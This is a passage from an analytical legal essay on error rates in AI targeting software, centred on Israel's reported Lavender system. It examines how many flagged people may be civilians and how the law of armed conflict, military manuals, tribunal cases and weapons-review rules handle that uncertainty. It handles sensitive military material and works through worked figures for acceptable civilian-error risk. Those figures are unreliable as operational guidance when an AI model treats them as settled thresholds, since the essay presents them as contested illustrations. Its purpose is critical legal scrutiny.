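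The 10% figure could be too high because of the sex check. If the staff drew their sample before officers like B. removed the women, their count included some mistakes that those officers would later catch, and fewer than 10% of the remaining men would be civilians.

The army could also have easily made a second estimate of the error rate by counting the women on the list. If the two groups' military wings have no women, Lavender was wrong about every woman it marked. Suppose that 4% of the names were women's, and that the software was as likely to mark a civilian man as a civilian woman. Then civilian men would make up roughly another 4% of the list. Their true share would probably be higher, since men's calls and movements are more likely to resemble a fighter's. None of the officers mentioned such a calculation.

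### Learning without confirmed civilians

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the 2023 presentation as positive-unlabelled learning. It had no access to Lavender, so the link between the method and Lavender is an inference. An ordinary spam filter learns from emails marked as spam and emails marked as genuine. In positive-unlabelled learning, the developers have confirmed examples of only one group. The method would suit an army that has confirmed examples of militants but has not labelled anyone else. The unlabelled people would be a mixture of civilians and unidentified militants.

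The developers train a program to distinguish the known militants from everyone else, and it gives its highest scores to the unlabelled people who most resemble them. If the known militants are a random sample of all militants, the developers can convert these scores into probabilities:

probability of being a militant = probability of being a known militant / c

If the militants the army already knows are a random sample of all militants, the probability that a person with given traits is a militant equals the probability that such a person is a known militant, divided by c, the share of all militants the army knows. For example, if the army knows one in three militants, a person with a 20% probability of being a known militant has a 60% probability of being a militant. But the army knew senior operatives much better than junior ones, so its examples were not a random sample. It also could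 not calculate c without knowing how many militants there were.

The same missing number makes it hard to measure mistakes. Developers can hold back some known militants from training and see how many the program finds, as the NSA did with its seven couriers. They cannot run the same test on civilians without a list of confirmed civilians. If a program finds 90% of the militants held back and marks 30,000 of 1,000,000 unlabelled adults, those figures do not show how many of the 30,000 are civilians.

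- If 30,000 of those adults are militants, it has found 27,000 of them, and 3,000 of the marked names, or 10%, are wrong.
- If only 10,000 are militants, it has found 9,000, and 21,000 of the marked names, or 70%, are wrong.

The developers would see the same test results in both cases. To tell the cases apart, they need an estimate of the number of hidden militants from some other source.

One shortcut for estimating the false-positive rate is to treat all unlabelled people as civilians. The NSA did this with 100,000 random phones in Pakistan, where couriers were so rare that the assumption hardly affected the estimate. In Gaza, 30,000 fighters would be about one in 20 adult men. Developers who took the shortcut there would count many correctly identified fighters as mistakes and so overstate the rate.

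Human Rights Watch writes that the process relies to a large degree on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This is too harsh on the method, which can rank people usefully even without confirmed civilians. The criticism applies better to the error rate, because an army cannot learn from a good ranking alone how many of the people at the top are civilians. The manual check avoided part of this problem. Staff examined marked names directly, so they could estimate the share marked wrongly without knowing how many militants lived in Gaza, provided they could recognise civilians.

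### Who counts as a militant

The checkers also needed a definition of a correct identification. +972 Magazine describes the check as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", yet reports, from B.'s account, that the 10% counted as errors did not belong to Hamas's military wing. These tests differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and rescue workers, who are generally civilians in law.

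In a hypothetical list of 100 marked people, 70 are fighters, 20 work for the Hamas-run government and ten have no connection to Hamas. The error rate is 10% if anyone affiliated with Hamas counts as correctly marked, but 30% if only members of the military wing do. Some people are hard to classify under any definition. One officer asked whether a man who had left Hamas, or who helped it without being paid, was an operative.

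A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Its training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Even if one thought these employees deserved to die, he said, training on their data would lead the software to select other people who communicate as they do. A rescue coordinator who makes dozens of calls after an explosion, for example, communicates much like a hospital manager. If the people checking the results used the same loose definition, they would count a rescue worker on the list as a correct identification.

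The threshold also changed. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings. When they defined an operative more broadly, Lavender flagged police and civil defence personnel, and he thought it a shame to waste bombs on them. The list of 37,000 was the longest that Lavender produced, and the officers did not say what the threshold was when the staff drew their sample. If the army lowered it afterwards, the error rate probably rose above 10%, because the names that a lower threshold adds are the most doubtful.

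The length of the list gives some reason to suspect this. If 90% of the 37,000 people on it were militants, Lavender had found 33,300 militants. But US and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to the Guardian. Islamic Jihad's members could make up the difference only if there were many of them. For example, if Lavender had found 80% of 30,000 Hamas fighters, it would also have needed to find 9,300 from Islamic Jihad.

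The pre-war estimates may have been too low. In August 2025 the same outlets reported on a database in which Israeli military intelligence listed more than 47,000 people as active in the two military wings. If that number is right, Lavender could have found 33,300 militants and still missed almost a third of the total. The database is weak evidence, though, because the army compiled it using its own view of who was a militant and may have used software like Lavender to do so.

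### What strikes and death tolls can show

An army can rarely learn from its strikes which targets it had wrongly identified as fighters. After a bomb has destroyed a house in enemy territory, the attacker usually cannot identify the bodies or find out what each man did for a living. The target's phone may go silent, but it would do so whether he was a fighter or a civilian. If Hamas publicly mourns him as a member, that confirms the identification, but the lack of such a statement would not prove that he was a civilian.

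A strike may also kill someone other than the person on the list. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". Checking a name's affiliation might not have caught this, since a phone can change hands after the check. If 10% of the names were wrong, and someone else had the phone in 10% of the remaining cases, 19% of the strikes would be aimed at the wrong person. In other cases the bomb hit the target's home while he was away, because officers had not verified in real time that he was there.

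The IDF denies ignoring the outcomes of its strikes, according to *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026). But it has not published a count of the people it attacked as militants and later found to be civilians.

The database reported in August 2025 also recorded deaths, and in May 2025 it listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted some 53,000 deaths, so named fighters were about 17% of the dead. This is strong evidence that most of the people killed were not fighters whom Israeli intelligence could name. The share cannot be used to calculate Lavender's error rate, because it does not separate bystanders from people attacked by mistake. Fighters would be about 17% of the dead if every strike hit the right man and also killed five bystanders, or if half the strikes were aimed at the wrong man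 and every strike also killed two bystanders. The figures also cover 19 months of shelling, ground combat and air strikes, much of which had nothing to do with Lavender, and they leave out any fighters whom the army killed but could not name.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, writes that Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000 in January 2026, and that the army's deputy chief of staff described all of the dead as "terrorists". Under that definition, nobody killed after Lavender flagged them could count as an error.

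*‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) added more testimony in September 2026. It introduces their documentary of the same name, which is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and write that in many cases the target turned out not to have been present. The film adds less independent evidence than 24 new sources would, because Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation, and he and Szor had already published some of the soldiers' accounts in earlier reports. The 24 may therefore include some of the original six.

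The IDF responded that nobody can verify who the witnesses are or whether they served in the army. i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026) reports a more specific objection from a military official, who said that targeting has seven stages and that the people in the film worked only in the first and had no access to the others. If this is true, they may not have known that colleagues later removed wrong names from the lists. The objection could apply to the 2024 interviews too, although one of those officers said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes, which does not sound like first-stage work. The army could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many Lavender-marked names its analysts rejected at each later stage.

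## The view that an error rate is one fact in a reasonable commander's judgment

Lawyers have proposed four ways for a commander to treat an error rate. The first is to weigh it together with everything else she knows.

The view that a commander should weigh the error rate as one fact among others is the closest to what military manuals already say. Its defenders argue that the law requires a reasonable, good-faith judgment on the information available, and that no probability can replace that judgment.

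### Why the test is reasonableness

A commander decides with incomplete information against an enemy who is trying to deceive her, and people may die while she waits to learn more. Blank argues in *The Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that these conditions make certainty the wrong standard. Blank relies partly on the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges held that to prove an unlawful attack on a person, a prosecutor must show that "a reasonable person could not have believed" that the victim was a combatant. For proportionality, they asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", would have expected.

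These are tests for criminal guilt, so conduct can be careless without failing them. But states have described the commander's duty in similar terms. When they joined Additional Protocol I, Germany, Italy, Spain and several others declared that commanders have to decide based on their own assessment of the information reasonably available to them.

The states that drafted the treaty chose not to define how much doubt protects a person. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes two amendments they rejected that would have done so. Australia wanted attackers to presume that a person was a civilian until they had established otherwise. Belgium and Britain would have ended the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. Even the ICRC, which usually reads the law more strictly than armies do, wrote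 in 2009 that an attacker need only be as certain as the situation reasonably allows, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people.

On this view, a commander would be unreasonable to ignore the fact that 10% of the people on her list of fighters are civilians. But she usually knows more about each person than that overall rate. Suppose drone video shows one listed man carrying rockets to a launcher, which a fighter is 20 times as likely to do as a civilian. The chance that he is a civilian falls from 10% to about 0.6%. Suppose informants report that another man opens a bakery at five every morning, which a civilian is five times as likely to do as a fighter. The chance that he is a civilian rises to about 36%. A rule that approved or rejected the whole list based on the 10% error rate would treat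 the two men alike.

Blank also points out that the same law binds armies with satellites and militias without them. It still binds a well-equipped army after an enemy has jammed its sensors. A numerical limit would assume that every attacker can measure its errors. She warns that drones and precision weapons have already led the public to expect a certainty that the law never required.

### Schmitt and Schauss's sliding scale

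Schmitt and Schauss, who both taught at the US Naval War College, worked out this view in most detail. They deny that the law contains a fixed level of certainty like the standards of proof in criminal and civil courts. Instead, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They write the test for identifying a target as an inequality, and an attack is lawful when

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the harm if the target is a civilian × probability of that harm

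The "desired effect" is what the death would do to the enemy's operations, such as disrupting its command. The probability of achieving it is the product of three factors: the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon kills the person, and the strength of the link between the death and the effect. The probability of harming a civilian is the chance that the identification is wrong multiplied by the chance that the weapon kills. A bomb is as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter, so that chance cancels out. If p is the probability that the person is a civilian and n is the strength of the link, the condition becomes

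p / (1 − p) < n × (value of the effect / value of a civilian's life)

The left side is the ratio of civilians to fighters among people who carry the same risk, so an error rate can be used directly in the test. The table shows how many civilian lives the effect must be worth for a strike to pass.

| Chance that the person is a civilian | Minimum value if the death is sure to produce the effect | Minimum value if it has a one-in-ten chance of doing so |
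|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 4 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |

Schmitt and Schauss would object to these numbers, since they call their formulas a "cognitive framework" and say that nobody can put exact values on the factors involved. The arithmetic still illustrates how the acceptable risk of error rises with the target's military value. A 10% risk might be acceptable for a leader whose death would halt an offensive, but too high for a guard whom the group would replace by evening. Schmitt and Schauss likewise write that uncertainty which is tolerable for a command target might rule out an attack on a lower-level fighter.

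The scale for identifying a target has a lower limit, because an attacker may never act on speculation alone. It is also stricter in one respect than the formula for proportionality. It blocks an attack if the risk of harm merely equals the expected benefit, while the proportionality formula blocks one only if the expected civilian harm is "excessive".

Other scholars who tie certainty to context would set firmer minimums. Geoffrey Corn, whom Schmitt and Schauss discuss, borrows levels of proof from the American law on police searches. He would require only reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and equipment, but a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) for civilians who take part in the fighting. Adil Haque starts from a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant and raises the requirement steeply as the target becomes less important, because he holds that killing an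 innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one. If a classifier gave a man a 90% chance of being a fighter, a strike on him would easily meet Corn's standard. If the man did only minor office work for the group, Haque might require near-certainty and reject the strike. Schmitt and Schauss answer that Haque imports moral philosophy into the law.

### The sliding scale and Lavender

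In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024), Schmitt asks whether the attacker had reasonable grounds to believe that a person was a lawful target. He sees nothing inherently unlawful in using Israel's Lavender software to help answer that question. Such systems bring together intelligence that a hurried analyst might miss, and he thinks an army could in some circumstances breach its duty of precaution by not using them. He regards the reported 20-second check as one step in a longer process and thinks critics should not judge it in isolation.

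Schmitt's article does not mention the 10% error rate. He acknowledges having no first-hand knowledge of how the army used the software, and he accepts the army's description of Lavender as a database with no predictive function. The 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch examined casts doubt on that description. If the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine are right, there was often little checking beyond the 20 seconds. Schmitt does call reports that analysts accepted the output without further assessment "especially troubling", and he writes that the systems help only if the process behind their output is accurate and reliable. An error rate is evidence of whether a system meets that condition.

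Much of what the officers described would fail the sliding-scale test, which requires more certainty about junior fighters than about senior ones because each junior fighter's death achieves less. According to the officers, the army cross-checked the evidence on each senior operative in earlier wars, but later let officers approve junior operatives as targets in seconds. The army could reply that killing thousands of junior fighters would achieve a great deal in total, but Schmitt and Schauss wrote their test for a single attack.

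### What the manuals require, as law and as policy

Armies express the certainty they want in words, and some of those words state a legal duty while others only record an order.

| Standard | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US positive identification | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is lawful | Policy, in rules of engagement |
| US counterterrorism policy of 2013 | "Near certainty" about the target, and that no non-combatant will be hurt | Policy |
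| US Law of War Manual, 2023 text | A presumption of protection unless the information indicates a military objective | The Department of Defense's reading of the law |
| British manual of 2004 | Civilian treatment in cases of "substantial doubt" | Britain's reading of the law |
| NATO targeting doctrine of 2016 | A presumption of civilian status for objects but not for people | Alliance doctrine, with a newer edition from 2021 |

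US forces adopted positive identification at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Schmitt and Schauss, who trained soldiers in these rules, found that the word "positive" misleads people into thinking that the law fixes a level of certainty. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, can demand more than the law does, and a later order can remove the extra demand. For example, the "near certainty" policy for strikes outside the United States and away from active battlefields changed quickly while the law of targeting stayed the same. President Biden's 2022 version required near certainty both that the target was correctly identified and that civilians would not be harmed. In February 2025, CBS News reported that the Trump administration had loosened the limits on such strikes.

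The Law of War Manual matters more because it sets out what the Department of Defense believes the law requires, though the Department noted that the manual does not necessarily represent the views of the whole US government. The original 2015 edition, quoted in Articles of War's *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023), denied any legal presumption of civilian status. The 2023 text makes that presumption the starting point for a commander's good-faith judgment, and the Department does not appear to have revised it since. Voss writes in *Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (2023) that the update significantly changes the Department's interpretation of the law but creates confusion about how to apply it.

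Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, identifies one source of that confusion in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published by Articles of War. The manual does not say how much information overcomes the presumption, and a footnote warns against importing courts' rules of evidence. The manual's example is a case where no information identifies a person as a combatant or other member of the armed forces. Cox concludes that the presumption adds nothing and suggests that practitioners ignore it. His criticism is fair for that example, but a classifier produces some such information about everyone it lists. In the hypothetical city where 79% of the names on the list belonged to civilians, being listed still raised a person's chance of being a fighter from 0.3% to 21%. Most people would say that a 21% chance does not "indicate" a military objective, but the manual's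 wording does not settle the question.

The British manual requires more doubt than the treaty does before a commander must treat someone as a civilian, and it states that this rule does not override her duty to protect her own troops. A British and an American officer could therefore read the same file, apply their own manuals correctly and still disagree about whether to treat the person as a civilian.

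### The 200-metre margin in *Gotovina*

International judges have tried at least once to use a numerical margin of error to judge an attack. In August 1995 Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns held by Croatian Serbs. The prosecution at the Yugoslavia tribunal argued that the gunners had attacked the towns themselves and not just the military targets in them. The judges had evidence of where many shells had landed, but they had to infer what the gunners had aimed at. In 2011 the trial chamber decided that a shell which landed within 200 metres of an identified military target had probably been aimed at it. The chamber treated shells that fell farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack, and relied heavily on them when it convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

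The appeals chamber acquitted him in 2012 by three votes to two. All five judges agreed that the trial chamber had failed to justify the 200-metre margin. The trial chamber had not linked the figure to any evidence, and it had applied it to all four towns although the guns had fired from different distances. It had also accepted that wind and air temperature affect accuracy but had not adjusted the margin for them.

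One margin could not suit every gun. Suppose a careful crew's shells scatter evenly around the target in a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 60 metres in each direction, about 0.4% of the shells land more than 200 metres from the target. If the crew fires from farther away and the standard deviation is 100 metres, about 14% do. The trial chamber's 200-metre margin would have counted that 14% as evidence of a crime.

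The appeal judges objected to a margin of error that lacked evidence and took no account of the conditions. They did not rule out margins of error altogether, though defenders of the reasonable-commander standard can cite the appeal as a warning against numbers. An army could meet both objections by measuring an error rate on recent names from the same city, but a rate borrowed from another war would not meet either. Judge Fausto Pocar, who dissented, complained that the majority had rejected the 200-metre margin without saying what standard should replace it.

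The case is also an imperfect precedent for classifiers. The trial chamber used its margin after the event to infer what the gunners had intended. It did not decide how much error a commander may accept beforehand. The prosecution's brief, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, comes closer to that question. It argued that the military advantage of an attack depends on the chance of hitting the target, and that the weight of civilian harm depends on how likely that harm is.

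### How much error the standard can absorb

The main weakness of the view is that the commander sets the target's value, and every error rate in the table of values passes if she sets it high enough. Only the ban on acting on speculation limits her, and nobody has said what probability counts as speculation. Two commanders with the same list could reach opposite decisions, and a court that applied the *Galić* test would convict either of them only if no reasonable person could have shared that commander's belief.

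Words such as "reasonable certainty" do not narrow the range much, because people attach very different probabilities to them. In 1964 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described a 1951 estimate he had helped write, which called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The soldiers, lawyers and investigators who judge an air strike have much less in common than these analysts, who worked in one office and were writing about one event. Marchant (2019), in *Know Your Enemy*, compared American, British and German practice and studied several attacks on mistaken targets. She found that different groups understood the required standard of intelligence differently, and argued that states should disclose more of their targeting rules.

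What counts as reasonable also depends on how armies train their officers. Modirzadeh's *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (2025) describes an effort by US military lawyers to prepare commanders for a large war against an enemy such as China. The lawyers want officers to stop mistaking the strict policies of the counterterrorism years for law. The paper retells a scenario by two American generals and a military lawyer, in which a Major Casey must decide whether to strike what look like apartment buildings that probably hold high-priority enemy weapons. He cannot reach his lawyer or his headquarters. He concludes that the strike would be lawful, although it might kill tens of civilians or even a hundred, but he hesitates because he remembers the criticism of earlier strikes in Afghanistan. The generals and the lawyer want training to remove that hesitation. Modirzadeh notes that others see the hesitation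 as perhaps the last chance for moral and legal reflection.

The military lawyers are right that policy is not law, and an officer who confuses the two may fail to stop an attack on his own forces. But if a generation of officers learns to accept more risk, the reasonable commander will accept more risk too, even if no state has agreed to change the rule. There are signs of such a shift. In September 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States had sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, part of an effort it had co-founded.

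The standard is also hard for outsiders to apply, because it depends on what the commander knew, which armies usually keep secret. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this law cannot give the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians.

### Whether a number would work better

Defenders of the view reply that any fixed limit would be arbitrary. If the law allowed lists on which 10% of the names were wrong, lawmakers would have to explain why 11% was a violation. Defenders can also argue that armies would manipulate their figures to meet the limit. Suppose 40 of the 200 people on an army's list are civilians, so 20% of the names are wrong. The army could add 200 fighters it had already identified by other means, which would lower the share to 10% without removing any civilians. It could also widen its definition of a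 militant or count every inconclusive case as correct.

The enemy could exploit a limit too. Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* quotes an objection from the Pentagon's old manual that fighters would take advantage of a presumption of civilian status by mixing with civilians. A numerical limit would create a similar incentive, since a group that made its members hard enough to tell from civilians could push every classifier's error rate above the limit. A limit can also become a permission, because officers who are allowed to be wrong about one name in ten have less reason to examine each name.

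The charge of arbitrariness is the weakest of these objections. Speed limits are arbitrary too, and they still tell drivers and police what to do. Gaming is a real problem, but a loose definition of a militant makes a commander's judgment look better as much as it does an error rate. Armies also choose numbers when the law doesn't require them, as Israel's reportedly did when it approved Lavender and set limits on civilian deaths. Leaving numbers out of the legal standard makes it harder for outsiders to challenge the ones armies choose.

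A better argument against a single limit is that the same list can include a rocket crewman and a baker, and an average error rate doesn't distinguish between them. This is a good reason to judge each name separately, which the reasonable-commander standard allows. The average is still useful because it shows the commander how sceptical to be before she opens a file. But the *Galić* test covers only her use of the information available to her, so she can pass it without an error rate if nobody gave her one.

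## The view that error rates must be measured and reduced as a precaution

A commander who was never given an error rate can still pass the *Galić* test. Wolf would close that gap with the duty to verify targets in Article 57. On his reading, an army must find out how often its targeting software is wrong if it can feasibly do so. It must also keep reducing the errors as long as the next improvement benefits civilians more than it burdens the army. An investigator who accepted this view would examine both what the army did in the months before a strike and what the commander believed on the day.

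### Five stages at which errors arise

Wolf divides the use of targeting software into five stages and would require feasible precautions at each.

1. Legal qualification. Lawyers and commanders decide who or what is a lawful target, often as a class, such as all active members of an armed group. If they wrongly include the group's civil servants, software that finds civil servants perfectly will produce a list with many civilians on it.
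2. Choice of method. The army decides whether soldiers will classify people unaided or with software. If the slower human method makes fewer mistakes, choosing it is a precaution, but Wolf does not assume that it does.
3. Choice of features. Some features are the very thing that makes a person a target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Others are proxy features. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the enemy's forces and not because of their clothes. It is a far better proxy than a habit of changing phones.
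4. Classification. The software applies the features, and a person accepts or rejects the result. That person can ask whether the file looks plausible, or check something the software did not use, as officers reportedly did when they confirmed that Lavender's targets were male.
5. Identification and location. The army finds the person it has classified. An alert that a man has come home is wrong if only his phone has.

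An army that looks at all five stages may find a faster way to reduce its mistakes than improving the classifier. In the earlier example of a list with 10% wrong names and 10% borrowed phones, 19% of strikes would go to the wrong person. Halving either error rate would lower the total to 14.5%. Retraining the classifier might take weeks, while listening to a call to confirm who has the phone might take minutes.

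The stages also show why an army cannot simply rely on an error rate measured elsewhere. Wolf imagines software trained on data in which most targets belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The software may learn to treat the first group's appearance or dress as a sign of being a target. If the army then moves it to a region where the civilians also belong to that group, the unchanged software will mark many more civilians as targets.

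### When another check becomes a duty

Wolf calls establishing the error rate the first possible precaution in choosing features, because the value of later precautions depends on it. He compares software that is wrong about two in ten of the people it classifies as targets with software that is wrong about one in 100. A measure that halves the errors does much more good in the first case. The measure may therefore be compulsory there and optional in the second case, even if the burden of taking it is the same.

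Suppose an extra check on the commander's list of 200 names takes an analyst one hour per name and identifies half the civilians on the list.

| Wrong share before the check | Civilians on the list | Civilians the check removes | Analyst hours per civilian removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 200 |

Analysts will also reject some real fighters by mistake, which is a military disadvantage. If they reject 5% of the fighters, checking the worst list spares 20 civilians and eight fighters, while checking the best list spares one civilian and about ten fighters.

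Under Wolf's test, an army may therefore stop checking at a point that depends on how much staff and time checking requires. Two armies could lawfully stop at different error rates because one has more analysts or faces a less urgent threat. The test gives no figure for how many analyst hours a life is worth. Wolf notes that the comparison need not follow the same standard as proportionality, but that a commander still has to decide which of the two quantities outweighs the other.

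Wolf measures the benefit of checking in civilians not killed or injured, so checking is more valuable when the army plans to bomb homes. If a strike on a home would also kill three relatives, removing one wrong name spares four people.

The reported figures for Lavender can be used to estimate how long such a check might have taken, though Wolf uses the system only as an illustration and does not vouch for the reports. At 20 seconds a name, reviewing all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours. At an hour a name, 100 analysts working 12-hour days would have needed about a month. If 10% of the names were wrong and the longer check caught half of them, it would have removed 1,850 civilians from the list, or one for every 20 hours of review. The longer check would have slowed the campaign but not delayed its start by a month, because strikes could have begun before every name was reviewed.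 This weakens the argument that an army that had just suffered a large attack did not have a month to spare.

### Verifying the target and not just its category

Sari reaches a related conclusion by breaking the duty of verification into four parts. The attacker must gather information, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the target is lawful, and confirm that the person or object about to be attacked is the one the information describes. Approving a category of targets completes only some of these steps. Sari points out that an attacker who knows mobile rocket launchers are military objectives must still determine whether the vehicle in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

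The text of Article 57 supports him, since it refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and court rulings support him too. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the target, found none, and did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about the identity and activity of the particular civilian.

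An error rate fits best under the second part of Sari's duty, the assessment of reliability, although he does not say that armies must calculate one. He notes that the US Law of War Manual lists a review of the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information first among feasible precautions, and that several independent types of intelligence are preferable under Danish guidance. Reviewing the reliability of a classifier's output seems to require asking how often the classifier is wrong.

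Sari writes mainly about autonomous weapons, and he disagrees with the ICRC about them. By his account, the ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine. Because an autonomous weapon selects its targets after launch, its user must assess, before activating it, every strike it might make over the whole area and period of operation. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) observes that forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, but warns that those limits are loosening.

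Sari argues that the ICRC's rule would make every autonomous weapon that selects its own targets unlawful, because nobody can verify a particular object before the weapon has found it. The ICRC itself does not claim that all such weapons are unlawful. Sari would let machines do any part of verification that they can do to the standard the law requires, but he says the army must involve people if they could do it more reliably and their involvement is feasible. He also argues that a weapon that holds fire when its confidence falls below a set level implements the presumption of civilian status, provided that a reasonable commander would accept that level.

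Sari's argument about timing is stronger. But his solution requires someone to know before launch that the weapon can meet the standard, and only testing can show that. A weapon's stated confidence doesn't help if it is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. So on either view the user needs a measured error rate, most of all when nobody will look at the target before the weapon strikes.

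Sari compares two Israeli weapons that differ in how much such a test has to establish. The Harpy circles an area, searches for radar emissions that match a library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives onto the source, so the emission it detects is the feature that defines the target. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, compares what its camera sees with images of target types it has learned. If an army used it to search for targets on its own, whether it chose the right ones would depend on how well a vehicle's appearance indicates what the vehicle is.

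### Armoured vehicles and school buses

Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, works through such a case in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He imagines a drone that circles an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle and then dives into it. In tests, the drone recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them.

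The risk depends on how many vehicles and buses are in the area, which Trumbull does not say. Suppose there are ten armoured vehicles, the army has enough drones to attack everything they recognise, and the drones examine each object once.

| School buses in the area | Armoured vehicles attacked | Buses attacked | Share of attacks that hit buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 1 | 9% |
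| 2 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

The classifier is the same in every row. To get from 50% to 2% with all 100 buses still there, its developers would have to cut the rate at which it mistakes buses fiftyfold, from 10% to 0.2%. An operator could get the same result by keeping the drones away from 98 of the buses.

Trumbull proposes doing this with limits on place and time. The operator could find the schools in the area, program the drone to stay at least 500 feet from them, and launch it at night, when the buses are usually parked there. If some drivers take their buses home, more than two will remain outside the areas the drone avoids, and the middle row of the table shows how quickly the risk rises. Any bus the drone hits at night is also unlikely to have children on it. That reduces deaths but not mistakes, since an empty school bus is still a civilian object.

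A shorter flight also helps by giving the drone fewer chances to make a mistake. If it looked at each bus ten times and its errors were independent, it would misidentify 65% of buses at least once. With two buses in the area, about 12% of attacks would then hit a bus, up from 2%. The drone would tend to misidentify the same buses each time, so the true figure would be between 2% and 12%.

The test results also cover only the objects that somebody thought to include. If the area contained 1,000 lorries and the drone mistook 1% of them for armoured vehicles, it would attack ten lorries, which equals the worst case for buses. Trumbull's limits would not prevent those attacks, because lorries are not parked at schools overnight.

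Such limits are harder to apply to a list of people, because an army cannot use a line on a map to separate fighters from the civilians they live among. It can still raise the base rate by examining a narrower population, such as people seen at a rocket-launching site, but it would then have to measure the false-positive rate again for that group.

### What weapons reviews and testing rules require

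The law also requires some checking before a weapon reaches a commander. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe any tests.

Whether Article 36 covers software like Lavender is debatable. Under Sari's distinction, a decision-support system is not a weapon. But Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, and Wolf describes classifying people by proxy features as such a method. His reading fits the article's purpose better, because a program that chooses whom an army bombs can endanger more civilians than a new type of bomb.

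A review before adoption can establish a classifier's false-positive rate, but not what share of the people it later marks as fighters will be civilians, because nobody yet knows the base rate, the share of fighters among the people examined. For example, if a classifier marks 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians, civilians will make up no more than 10% of the people marked only where at least one in 11 of the people examined is a fighter. Reviewers could approve the software for such populations and require another review before the army uses it elsewhere, retrains it or lowers its threshold.

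The United States is not bound by Article 36, but US Army regulations require legal reviews of weapons, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds testing rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, its stated aim was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That wording covers both the error rate and the harm each error does. The 2023 version requires testing and evaluation. It also requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts behaving in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

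The update that the White House ordered on 5 June 2026 was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon, and says it is uncertain whether the rules will pass Congress.

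The directive concerns weapon systems, so it probably does not cover headquarters software that only produces a list of names. This leaves a gap in the testing rules. A drone that attacks vehicles by itself must go through the directive's tests, but a classifier used to propose thousands of people for attack may be exempt because a person approves each name, even if each approval takes only 20 seconds.

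The draft rules under international negotiation have the same gap. A group of government experts has been drafting rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its draft of 5 June 2026 covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The draft requires armed forces to use such weapons only in accordance with IHL and with human judgment and control suited to the context. Sari objects that it does not specify which parts of target verification a machine may perform.

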